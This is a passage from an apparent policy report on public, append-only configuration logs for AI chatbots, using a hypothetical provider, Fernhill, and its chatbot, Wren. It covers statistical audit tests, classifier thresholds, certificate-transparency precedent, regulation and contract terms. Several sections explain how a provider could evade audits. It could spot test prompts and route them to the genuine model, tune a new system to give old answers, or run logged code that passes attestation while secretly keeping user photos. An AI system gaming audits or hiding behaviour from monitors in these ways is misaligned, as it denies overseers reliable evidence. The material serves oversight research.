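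A log would make such questions harder to dismiss, because the test result would contradict Fernhill's own signed entries. Fernhill would then have to find an innocent cause, add a late entry or leave the contradiction unresolved. The escrow reviewers could also ask to see its deployment records.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to resold model access, cautions that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify the service.

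### How many alarms are false

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Run daily, it produces about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). At the 0.1% level, a daily test produces 0.37 a year, or about one every three years.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often real changes happen. Chauvin and colleagues' 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If unlogged changes to Wren were that frequent and the test detected all of them, about 95% of the alarms at the 5% level would still be false, as would 30% of those at the 0.1% level.

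More tests mean more false alarms. A group that tested all 40 of Fernhill's services every day at the 0.1% level would get about 15 a year, and hourly tests of a single service would give nine. The confirmation in step 4 reduces false alarms with few extra tests. If the first test and the confirmation both use the 1% level, a daily test of one service leads to about four confirmations a year, and both tests give a false alarm only once in 27 years. Across 40 services, this still happens three times every two years, so a third round is worthwhile before a public accusation.

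Requiring a second test to confirm the first also makes it easier to miss a real change. If each test detects a given change 77% of the time, both detect it 59% of the time. If the change lasts, the tester can repeat both tests every day, and the probability of missing it falls to 7% after three days. If a prompt is live for only a few hours, like the Grok edit of May 2025, there may be no time for a second test.

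These figures assume that the results are independent, which is only partly true. If the reference sample is unusual, every later comparison with it, including the confirmation, is more likely to raise an alarm. A large reference sample reduces this problem. A permutation test at the 0.1% level also needs at least 999 shuffles, and 10,000 would give a steadier result.

### Providers that recognise the tests

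A provider can pass the test by treating the tester differently from other users. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions and sends the matches to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. A prompt containing only "x", or 50 requests to pick a colour, would be easy to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider could change its system and then tune the new version to give the old answers to the expected questions.

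Miao and colleagues give most weight to the strongest evidence when they combine their five results. This offers some protection, because one prompt that the provider fails to recognise can be enough to raise an alarm. They concede that relays which recognise audit requests remain an open problem.

Private prompts are a better defence. A tester could write 500 questions that resemble ordinary use, collect ten answers to each as a reference, and use a new set of 25 for every test. The reference would take 5,000 requests, and the questions would last for 20 tests. Fernhill will see all 500 questions while the tester collects the reference, so the requests should come from many accounts and arrive among other traffic. The tester can publish a salted hash of the list beforehand and reveal the list with the findings, to show that nobody picked the questions to suit the result.

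Providers can also make testing more expensive or remove API features it depends on. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Chauvin and colleagues know of no motive for the change. At the prices they used, it would raise the cost of hourly log-probability tracking only from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year. If providers withheld log probabilities or fixed the temperature, testers could not use the most sensitive methods and would have to compare ordinary text, which is slower.

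### Terms of service and a safe harbour

Testers may also breach a provider's terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers in the Silent Updates Scorecard have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products.

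A university that checks a log is unlikely to be building a competitor, so the broader clauses may not apply to it. But the provider makes the first decision about whether they do, and it can close the account before the university has a chance to object. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between rivals, so it is weak evidence of how a provider would treat academics, but the risk of losing access might still deter a small research group.

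Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim, and notify the provider within a fixed period.

To help with configuration logs, the safe harbour should let testers give notice after the test, since a warning beforehand would let Fernhill prepare. It should also protect the use of private prompts and multiple accounts, which testers need in order to avoid detection but which a provider might treat as abuse. A strict ban on commercial aims would exclude paid auditors, and perhaps business customers such as the hospital chain Marlow. Marlow can ask for the right to test Wren when it negotiates its contract, without waiting for a new law.

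## What a logged change does and does not show

Entry 212 records that on November 10, 2026, Fernhill added a sentence about medicine doses to Wren's prompt and raised the blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. Even if every proof for this entry passes and outside tests find no sign of unlogged changes to Wren, the proofs do not show that the change was fine.

### Six separate claims

| Claim about entry 212 | What supports it | What remains open |
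|---|---|---|
| It existed by a certain time | An inclusion proof and a tree head with dated witness signatures | When the servers began to use it |
| Nobody has altered it since | Its hash, consistency proofs and the witnesses | Whether it was true to begin with |
| Fernhill signed it | Fernhill's signature | Whether someone stole the key |
| Wren's servers used it | A receipt or, better, an attestation | Other machines and other times |
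| They used nothing else | A device that refuses unlogged configurations | Users whose software doesn't check |
| Its effect was harmless | Nothing in the log, only evaluations and judgement | Whatever the evaluations missed |

Witness signatures from 13:58 on November 10 prove that the entry existed by then. Only Fernhill's statement supports the start time of 14:00, and Fernhill could have made the change in October.

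The fifth claim is the hardest to support because it covers every answer to every user. Alice's app can establish it for her own answers by connecting only to servers with a logged configuration. Outside tests can find a counterexample but can't rule one out.

How far a verifier gets with these claims depends on how much of the entry is visible:

- **Hash only.** The verifier can confirm the first three claims. If Fernhill copies the hash of every unchanged field, the verifier can also see that the prompt and threshold changed while the routing rules and tools did not. Whether Wren now refuses more or fewer requests remains unknown.
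- **Escrowed review.** A reviewer reads the old and new thresholds, recomputes the hashes, and can announce that the threshold went up. Everyone else relies on the reviewer's word. The reviewer has seen the record but not the servers, so the fourth claim stays open.
- **Full text.** Anyone can read the new sentence and try Wren with questions about doses. If Wren answers questions it used to refuse, the servers probably use the logged configuration, though this is still only indirect evidence.
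- **Full text with attestation.** The verifier knows that a particular machine loaded entry 212, provided the hardware is sound. This settles the fourth claim for that machine, and the fifth for users whose apps reject all others.

None of these levels settles the sixth claim. Camargo makes the same point about attestation, which can establish that a policy ran but not that it is neutral, fair or lawful.

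### Two programs that passed the same checks

An experiment from November 2026 shows that much can go wrong even when every check succeeds. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) imitated Apple Reference Image. This service uses Apple's Private Cloud Compute to turn the raw pixels of an iPhone photo into a picture with proof of its origin. Their testbed was a simplified model running on ordinary processors, not Apple's system, and they do not claim that Apple keeps or learns from anyone's photos.

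Two servers ran different programs that each resized a photo, re-encoded it and returned it. The second program also ran one AI training step on a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photo and stored part of the result. A signing key stood in for the attestation hardware, and a signed Merkle tree contained the hashes of both programs. The client accepted an answer only if the signatures verified and the program's hash was in the tree.

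Both servers passed these checks for all 27 photographs and returned files that were identical byte for byte. When the researchers removed the second program's hash from the log, the client rejected that server, so the checks were working.

The stored data took up about 48 kilobytes per photo and was as good as a copy of the small version. A training step computes gradients, which measure how the network's error would respond to a small change in each of its numbers. For one neuron in the first layer of a simple network, the gradient of the weights equals the gradient of the bias (a constant that the neuron adds) multiplied by the input x:

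∇W = ∇b · x

Dividing ∇W by ∇b therefore gives back x, the pixels of the photo. The rebuilt pixels differed from the originals by at most 0.00000006, which is a rounding error.

Recovering a photo exactly in this way requires a suitable first layer and a separate gradient for each photo. These requirements limit what the experiment shows about AI training in general, but they hardly matter for a log, because a logged program could save the photo itself instead. The extra work delayed the second server's answers by at most about two milliseconds, which users would be unlikely to notice.

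The two programs had different hashes, and anyone with the second program's code could have found the extra step, but the client had no way to check whether anyone had looked. Wren's `build` field has the same weakness. An entry that changes only `build` could introduce a faster scheduler or a routine that stores medical questions, and the proofs would be valid either way.

Husain and Nguyen recommend independent review of each program and limits on what it can do, such as no permanent storage and no outgoing connections unless a task requires them. The limits are important because a neural network's weights can produce complicated behaviour that reviewers cannot see by reading the code around them.

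### Reading a threshold change

A higher blocking threshold lets more requests through, but how many more depends on the classifier's scores. If F(t) is the share of requests that score below t, then raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 unblocks

N · (F(0.90) − F(0.80))

requests out of N. The table shows two invented classifiers that each refuse 20,000 of a million requests at the old threshold.

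| Score | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 980,000 | 980,000 |
| From 0.80 to just under 0.90 | 50 | 11,000 |
| 0.90 or higher | 19,950 | 9,000 |

Entry 212 would look the same with either classifier, although the change unblocks 50 requests with classifier A and 11,000 with classifier B. The 11,000 are more than half of all the requests Wren used to refuse.

Real classifiers differ in how much a threshold change affects their verdicts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two classifiers that screen a model's answers. One writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, so moving its threshold would change almost nothing. The other, which Na built, gives a score directly and uses the whole range. These results come from benchmark questions, and live traffic could produce a different spread.

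The number of unblocked requests also doesn't show whether they are dangerous. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would unblock that frame, which most people would probably prefer. The effect also varies between groups of users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the same safety classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a harder set, so chemists may gain far more from a higher threshold than other users do.

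Fernhill's test results may not carry over to live traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new kinds of legitimate tasks, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports that thresholds meant to give a 5% false alarm rate gave 5% to 6% on one test set and 17% to 20% on another.

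A new classifier version can change the scale of the scores. Suppose version 8 of Wren's classifier gives each request the square of its version 7 score. A request that scored 0.90 now scores 0.81, so version 8 with a threshold of 0.81 refuses the same requests as version 7 with a threshold of 0.90. A reader who saw only the thresholds would think Fernhill had become stricter. If Fernhill instead left the threshold at 0.90, Wren would start answering requests that version 7 had scored between 0.90 and about 0.95.

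OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns developers that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes calibrating a new version's scores to reflect how likely it is that content belongs in a category. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends that after any such update, an operator freeze the new classifier, score a fresh set of legitimate messages, and recompute the threshold before deployment.

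Fernhill could make its threshold changes much easier to interpret by also logging what share of a recent sample of requests Wren refuses before and after each change. For classifier B, a refusal rate that falls "from 2.0% to 0.9%" is more informative than a threshold that rises "from 0.80 to 0.90", and it helps attackers less. The escrow reviewers could check the figures.

### How much a short prompt edit can do

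The new sentence in Wren's prompt is seven words long, but its length is a poor guide to its effect. The line that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 was also short. Anthropic found that it had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so someone who read only the new words could easily have missed the problem.

Researchers disagree about how sensitive models are to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which prompt formats with the same meaning produced accuracies up to 76 percentage points apart. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. They tried 12 wordings on seven models and six benchmarks. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid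 scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

The strongest models are even steadier on some tests. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly on the American law school entrance test, whether they had no special prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. Scores this high leave little room for a prompt to help, but a seriously harmful prompt would have lowered them noticeably.

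Steady averages can hide changes in individual answers, though. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of answers, and for 27% of the questions, some of the 12 wordings led to a right answer and others to a wrong one.

Many system prompt edits are also meant to change something other than accuracy. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that a prompt could change which evidence a model selected without improving its final verdict. Fernhill's line recommending a partner pharmacy would be such an edit. With it, Wren could get the same exam results as before and still send its users to a different pharmacy.

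Adding an instruction doesn't guarantee a large effect either. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) compared a model's answers to 20 new questions before and after people revised its prompt using one of two methods. On average, the revisions changed three or four answers, but four people's revisions changed none.

The kind of instruction seems to matter more than its length. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined 17 models and found that instructions about persona and format changed the models' internal computation deeply, while safety instructions barely changed it. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading models. If it does, readers of a log would tend to overestimate the effect of a new line that forbids something dangerous and underestimate the effect of one that changes Wren's tone. Stock phrases may also have side effects. *Why Prompt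 Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) links added phrases such as "make sure to" and "do not" with lower scores on maths problems, though one dataset accounts for part of the link.

### Finding out which part was responsible

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that users who can't see a system prompt may mistake its effects for traits of the model. Testing alone can't correct the mistake, because of Camargo's proof that serving software can make an old model answer exactly like a new one, a result called the non-identifiability proposition. Suppose a user asks Wren to name a pharmacy, and Fernhill wants to favour Cedar:

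| Pharmacy | Old model's probability (P) | Multiply by Q/P | What users get (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50% | 0.4 | 20% |
| Birch | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| Cedar | 20% | 2.5 | 50% |

A second system could have a model that gives the probabilities Q by itself and serving software that changes nothing. Users of both systems would get Cedar half the time, so no number of answers can show which system they are using.

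Camargo adds that hidden prompts, retrieved documents and further training can overlap in the same way. An auditor needs evidence besides the answers, such as the model's weights or an attested record of its components.

A configuration log provides such a record. If Wren starts to favour Cedar on a day when the model's hash stays the same and `build` changes, the serving software is the likely cause, provided Fernhill's entries are true and complete. This is still an inference from timing. Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail shows the order of events and not that one caused another.

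Entry 212 is hard to interpret because Fernhill changed two things at once. If Wren answers more medicine questions on November 11, the cause could be the new sentence, the higher threshold or both. Fernhill could have found out which by testing all four combinations of old and new on small groups of users, or it could have made the changes a few days apart.

Anyone who publishes a finding about Wren should also give the log entry number. Camargo points out that a statement such as "Model X is biased" is incomplete if the bias came from a serving setup that has since changed.

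### A procedure for reading an entry

A monitor could read entry 212 as follows:

1. **Classify the change.** Compare every field with entry 211 instead of relying on the provider's list of changes. Entry 212 contains a new instruction and a looser threshold, and both make Wren readier to discuss medicines. The main danger is therefore harmful advice about doses. If the classifier's version had changed too, the old and new thresholds would not be comparable.
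2. **Rerun the relevant evaluations.** These should include ordinary questions about doses, questions from people who may intend an overdose, and a broad set on other subjects, since the damage may appear somewhere unexpected. The monitor needs answers from before November 10 for comparison, so it has to collect them regularly, before it knows what will change. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and a provider could publish such results with the entry.
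3. **Compare the answers.** Judge them by meaning, because a change in format can look like a loss of ability. Count refusals and recommendations separately from the overall score. If Wren used to refuse 20% of ordinary dose questions and now refuses 10%, the monitor needs about 200 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level. For a drop from 2% to 1%, it needs about 2,300.
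4. **Ask for the reason and test it.** Fernhill's logged reason is that Wren refused too many ordinary medicine questions. If that is the whole story, Wren should answer more of those and still refuse the dangerous ones. If it also answers more dangerous questions, the monitor should ask Fernhill for its own test results and for what the product safety lead knew when approving the change.

The escrow reviewers have to do part of this work, because only they can see the threshold. They can also ask for a sample of requests that scored between 0.80 and 0.90, with personal details removed, and judge how many Wren should have refused.

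### Who would do the reading

People regularly check certificate logs because a program can do most of the work and the results are useful to someone. Domain owners look for certificates they never ordered, and browser makers and companies such as Censys watch for their own reasons. Ordinary web users benefit without reading the logs.

This record is only partly encouraging for Wren. Software can detect immediately that a prompt has changed, but a person has to judge the new prompt because there is no list of the sentences a prompt should contain. Publishing the log does not guarantee that anyone will review it. Ojewale and colleagues note that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to the companies, and a log without outside readers would have the same effect.

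Some people, including Willison, already read prompts out of interest. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares that prompt with the one for Fable 5.0, including their instructions on when Claude should use lists and bullet points. Breunig linked to a copy in a collection of leaked prompts, whereas a log would give them a text signed by the provider. Such readers are good at spotting strange sentences, but they choose what to read, and they can't see hidden thresholds.

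They also couldn't keep up with Fernhill's 400 entries a day. If nine in ten changed only `build`, the other 40, at half an hour each, would take 20 hours a day, which is enough work for about three people. Language models could sort the entries and run the standard tests, so people would only have to handle the ones that look unusual.

Dividing the rest by expertise makes sense. Marlow's doctors can judge advice about doses better than a general monitor can. An AI security institute is better placed to assess changes that affect dangerous capabilities, and it could combine this with its work as an escrow reviewer. A university group or a paid monitor could read the prompts. One organisation should also be responsible for ensuring that somebody examines every entry, including those that change only `build`, which few people would choose to read.

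## Making providers keep the log

Monitors can only read the entries that exist, and Fernhill can stop writing them at any time. Certificate authorities don't have that freedom, because browsers reject unlogged certificates and the customer's website then stops working for most visitors.

### How Chrome made logging compulsory

Google's Chrome team raised the penalty for unlogged certificates in steps. According to Chromium's documentation, the first rule took effect on January 1, 2015, and covered only Extended Validation certificates, an expensive kind that also names the organisation behind a website. Chrome removed the special status of any that were unlogged but showed visitors no warning.

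Even this mild rule exposed misissued certificates at Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. On September 14, 2015, its Thawte brand issued a pre-certificate (the version an authority submits to the logs) for google.com. Google, which had not ordered it, found it in the logs. Symantec said it came from internal testing and counted 23 such test certificates. Google found more in the logs within a few minutes, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. From June 1, 2016, Chrome rejected any new Symantec certificate that was not in the logs.

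In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer used the logs to find more certificates that Symantec and its partners should not have issued. Google's investigation grew to cover at least 30,000 certificates whose checks it could not rely on, though Symantec disputed that number. Google phased out trust in the company's certificates, starting with Chrome 66 in April 2018, as 9to5Google notes. By Chrome 70, that October, the browser rejected all certificates from Symantec's old systems. Symantec had already sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

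The rule for everyone else took longer. The Chrome team announced it on October 24, 2016, then moved the deadline to support other browsers better (Sleevi, 2017, *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*). It ultimately applied to certificates issued after April 30, 2018. *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* (O'Brien, 2018) told authorities that visitors to a site with an unlogged certificate would see a full-page warning. The warnings began with Chrome 68 in July (The SSL Store, *Just Kidding*). Older certificates stayed valid, and companies could switch the rule off on devices they managed.

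The long notice period also helped honest authorities find their own mistakes. In the discussion below O'Brien's announcement, a GlobalSign engineer reported that some of the company's certificates had invalid proof of logging because its software had put certain fields in a different order from the logged version. A provider that hashes its configurations could easily make the same mistake, so a trial period before any penalty would be sensible for AI too.

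Chrome's threat was credible because one authority's certificate works as well as another's. A website that lost its Symantec certificate could buy a replacement elsewhere, often on the same day. Blocking a popular chatbot would be much more disruptive for its users.

### Nobody stands between Wren and its users

When Alice opens Wren in a browser, the browser checks that the page comes from Fernhill, but it has no access to the prompt, the classifiers or the routing rules. Fernhill also writes Wren's app, so only Fernhill could make the app refuse an unlogged configuration, and Fernhill is the company the log is supposed to constrain.

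iPhones and WhatsApp do refuse servers with unlogged software, but Apple and Meta wrote the software at both ends. That doesn't give an outsider the power to say no, and either company could release an update that drops the check.

No organisation today has all three things an outsider would need to take the browser's place: control of the software people use to reach Wren, evidence it can check automatically (such as a receipt or an attestation), and a willingness to cut people off from a service they like.

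### What could take the browser's place

The table compares the other ways to put pressure on a provider. As of December 2026, none of them appears to require a public, append-only log of configuration changes.

| Source of pressure | What it requires when a configuration changes | Who could detect an omission | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | Notice to the buyer if the change is harmful | The agency, with its own tests | Suspension or termination, with some costs |
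| EU AI Act and code of practice | Updated documents, mainly for regulators | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A public report, if the model is new or substantially modified | The attorney general, perhaps after a tip from staff | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
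| Laws against deception | Nothing, but public statements must be true | Regulators, customers or investors | Court orders, damages or fines |
| Enterprise contracts | Whatever the parties agree | The customer | Refunds, damages or termination |
| App stores and operating systems | Nothing about changes on the provider's servers | The store's owner, if it built a check | Removal of the app |
| Insurers and auditors | Internal records of changes | An auditor who samples them | A bad report or a refused claim |
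| Voluntary commitments | Whatever the provider promised | Users and journalists | Embarrassment |

**Public procurement** has moved fastest. On March 6, 2026, the US General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, released a draft AI clause. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given a contractor seven days to report any change it identified that materially weakened safety guardrails, increased bias or made answers less truthful. The report would have had to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor had evaluated it and any new drawbacks.

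Contractors objected to much of the draft. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026) and published a new version on June 17. GSA had narrowed the wording, but Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) found it still ambiguous and potentially onerous. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists protections that GSA added for contractors, including an exception for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before termination.

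GSA then put the clause into force without waiting for a formal rule. It used a class deviation, which took effect on October 19 and stands until GSA withdraws it or completes a rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause kept the seven-day notice. An agency can suspend a model at any time, but a contractor terminated for cause owes at most 25% of the affected order in decommissioning costs. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

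This is a duty to notify one customer, and it has two gaps that a log would close. First, the contractor decides whether a change is harmful enough to report, so Fernhill could classify its new sentence about medicine doses as an improvement and not report it. Second, the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem. Anthropic's reasoning bug in Claude Code began on March 26, 2026. If the company had identified it only on April 10, the day of the fix, a notice would not have been due until April 17.

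The clause is stronger on detection. It lets agencies run their own automated benchmarks on the system as their staff use it, and in the March draft GSA reserved the right to keep those benchmarks secret. Most outside researchers don't have a provider's consent to run secret tests on the live system.

**The EU AI Act** requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. Companies may show compliance by signing the accompanying code of practice, which commits them to keeping old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release. These versions resemble a history of configurations, but the company keeps them privately, can edit them, and mainly documents the model rather than its deployment configuration.

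For the models with the greatest risks, Measure 7.1 of the code also calls for a description of intended behaviour, including the system prompt, but this goes to the AI Office, not the public. The European rules leave terms such as "material change" vague. The Commission's guidelines give a numerical threshold for substantial modifications, but as Abraham and Bucknall note, it is based on computing power and mostly concerns fine-tuning. Editing a prompt takes no training, so no edit could reach the threshold.

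**State laws** in the US have a similar focus. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most heavily trained models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. A developer could replace a chatbot's prompt every day without triggering either duty, unless the edits amounted to a substantial modification. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The future of both laws is uncertain because a December 2025 presidential order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

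An engineer who knows about an unlogged change is better placed to expose it than any outside tester. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, but it mainly covers catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't protect someone who revealed Fernhill's pharmacy line.

**Liability for false statements** could be more effective than it seems, if providers make the right statement. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It usually obtains an order for a first offence, and a company that breaks the order pays civil penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation. SB 53 also bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Laws against deception could apply to a log entry that gives the wrong threshold, because the entry is a signed false statement.

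A missing entry is different, because silence is not usually a false statement. But if Fernhill also promises, on its website and in the log itself, that every configuration serving users has an entry, each omission makes that promise false. A provider with no log and no promise runs no such risk, so only companies that have already volunteered to keep a log and make the promise can be punished this way.

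**Enterprise customers** can write the duty into a contract. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the structure of GSA's clause, including time to test a new model while the old one still runs: 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava notes as a weakness that the contractor need only make "reasonable efforts" to provide this access. A buyer also needs its own test cases to make use of the testing period. A reseller can't control what the model's developer changes and can only pass on notices as they arrive.

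Few customers are large enough to dictate terms to a leading AI provider, but a group of hospitals or banks might be able to, as large retailers impose standards on their suppliers.

**App stores and operating systems** come closest to the browser's position. Apple and Google can remove an app from most phones, but they review only the app, not the servers behind it. An operating system that passes users' questions to outside chatbots could refuse to forward a question unless the chatbot's servers proved that they were running a logged configuration. Apple already has the technology for this. But both companies also sell AI products or depend on partners who do, so they might apply such a rule more strictly to rivals than to themselves.

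**Insurers and auditors** have weaker tools. SOC 2, a standard audit of online services, checks whether a company authorises, tests and documents its changes. These change records are probably the closest thing to a configuration log that large providers already keep. But the auditor examines only a sample, and customers usually see the report only under a confidentiality agreement. An insurer could refuse to pay for harm caused by an unlogged configuration, which would give the provider a financial reason to keep the log. Some insurers are instead excluding generative AI from general policies.

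**Voluntary commitments** are the easiest to make and to break. No one could fine xAI when it apparently stopped publishing changes to Grok's prompts. These commitments still have some value as a first step, because competitors may copy them and regulators can later make them compulsory.

### GovAI's proposal on model specifications

Even a complete configuration log doesn't show whether the system behaves as the provider says it should. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal published by the research organisation GovAI, addresses that question. A model specification, or spec, is a developer's description of how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI's, for instance, rules out sexual content involving minors. At the time of the proposal, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a spec.

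Chan proposes that developers publish a spec and then report regularly on how well their models follow it:

- For every behaviour in the spec, the safety report released with a model should include a test result, or explain why there is none.
- After release, the developer should keep measuring and publish the results, perhaps on a live dashboard.
- It should collect its significant violations in one place, with an account of how it investigated each one and what it changed.
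- It should describe its internal processes, such as which employee is responsible for the spec and whether staff may report serious violations to outsiders.

Protection against accidental or unauthorised prompt changes is one of these processes. Chan observes that xAI's risk framework of August 20, 2025, contained no such measures, even though Grok had posted antisemitic comments the month before. Chan attributes those comments to an unauthorised prompt change, but xAI blamed a code change. Chan also suggests that developers commit to hardware attestation, so that outsiders can verify that the live prompt matches the published one. Because attestation may slow a service down, a developer might adopt it only if it knows competitors will too, and published plans would help them coordinate.

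The proposal and the log would work well together. If Fernhill's spec says that Wren gives impartial health advice, a monitor who finds the pharmacy line in the log can point to the sentence it violates. If Fernhill's dashboard shows a fall in impartiality on a certain day, monitors can use the log to narrow down the cause. Without a log, Fernhill could promise to control prompt changes, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it did.

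Chan acknowledges that developers could misreport their results, and that readers may not know how to interpret a score of 95% or whether 98% at another company is better. A developer under pressure to score well could also make its spec vaguer or leave out the difficult parts. Chan leaves open whether governments should require any of this.

### The case against a legal mandate

A law could require every large provider to keep a configuration log. There are good reasons to hesitate.

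A public history of safety changes would help attackers, since each fix can reveal the weakness it repairs. A provider that realised it had revealed too much couldn't remove the entry, because the log is append-only. Escrow and delayed publication remove most of this risk. The date of each change would still be public, but outsiders can already detect many changes with cheap tests.

The trade-secret objection is harder to dismiss. Even if Fernhill hashes the sensitive fields, rivals could tell from 400 entries a day how often it experiments, which products it is working on and when something has gone wrong. Certificate logs are only a partial precedent. Chrome refused to let websites hide their domain names in the logs, partly because attackers could then hide theirs too, but other services were already collecting many of those certificates, whereas nobody is collecting Wren's routing rules.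 SB 53 is a better precedent because it lets developers remove trade secrets from their published documents if they describe and justify each removal and keep the full text for five years. A mandate could treat escrowed entries the same way. It would still expose the pace of Fernhill's work, and lawmakers would have to decide that the public's interest in knowing that pace outweighs Fernhill's interest in keeping it secret.

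Small companies would bear a proportionally heavier burden. The log software is free, but a firm with ten engineers would have to connect it to every route a change can take to users, find witnesses and reviewers, and probably pay a lawyer to read each published reason. Large providers might welcome such a rule because it would keep competitors out. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, raised related objections to GSA's June draft. It asked for phased implementation and lower compliance costs, and called some duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. A size threshold would address most of these concerns. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small firm that builds on another company's model could log its own prompt and refer to the larger company's entry for the rest.

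The most worrying possibility is that every provider complies with the law and nothing improves. Providers would log thousands of valid entries a year, each with a vague reason like "quality improvements". When a change harmed a user, the provider could point out that it had disclosed the change. Understaffed regulators would count entries because counting is easy, and lawyers might delay urgent fixes while they argued over wording. The law would also require a fixed list of fields, which engineers might stop using within a few years.

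No measure fully solves the problem of vague or unread entries. Hashes that the deployment system computes automatically leave less room for vague wording, and a levy on large providers could pay people to read the entries. Even an unread log would help investigators after a disaster, as intact records would have done at DigiNotar.

On balance, a narrow mandate seems justified for consumer services with many millions of users. It should require providers to log a hash of every component before a change goes live, let them put sensitive values in escrow, and leave the list of fields to a regulator who can update it. The penalty for omitting an entry must be much larger than the damage from publishing an embarrassing one. Otherwise, providers that leave odd lines of their prompts out of the log will do better than those that include them and are criticized for it.

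### A contract clause that makes an omission expensive

Business customers don't have to wait for a law. Marlow, the hospital chain, could ask for these terms when it next renews its contract with Fernhill:

1. Fernhill will not serve Marlow any configuration until the log contains an entry for it and at least five of the seven agreed witnesses have signed the tree head.
2. Fernhill will send a signed receipt with every answer, naming that entry.
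3. Marlow may test the live service at any time, with private questions and from several accounts, and need only inform Fernhill afterwards.
4. If a receipt is missing or names no valid entry, or if two successive tests show a change that the log does not, Fernhill will hand over its deployment records within ten working days. If it fails to do so, both parties will treat the configuration as unlogged from the earliest date the evidence supports.
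5. For each day or part of a day on which Fernhill serves an unlogged configuration, it will pay Marlow $10,000, for up to 90 days.
6. Fernhill owes nothing for a change it did not intend, provided that it proves this from its deployment records and logs the change within 24 hours of discovering it.
7. If Fernhill omitted an entry deliberately, Marlow may end the contract at once and recover any fees it has paid in advance.
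8. Marlow may share evidence of an omission with regulators and with Fernhill's other customers.

The payment in the fifth term has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because American courts generally won't enforce a fixed payment otherwise. The loss here is the cost of checking the affected answers. If Marlow's doctors ask Wren 1,000 questions a day, and a reviewer who costs $150 an hour needs four minutes per answer, reviewing one day's answers takes about 67 hours and costs $10,000.

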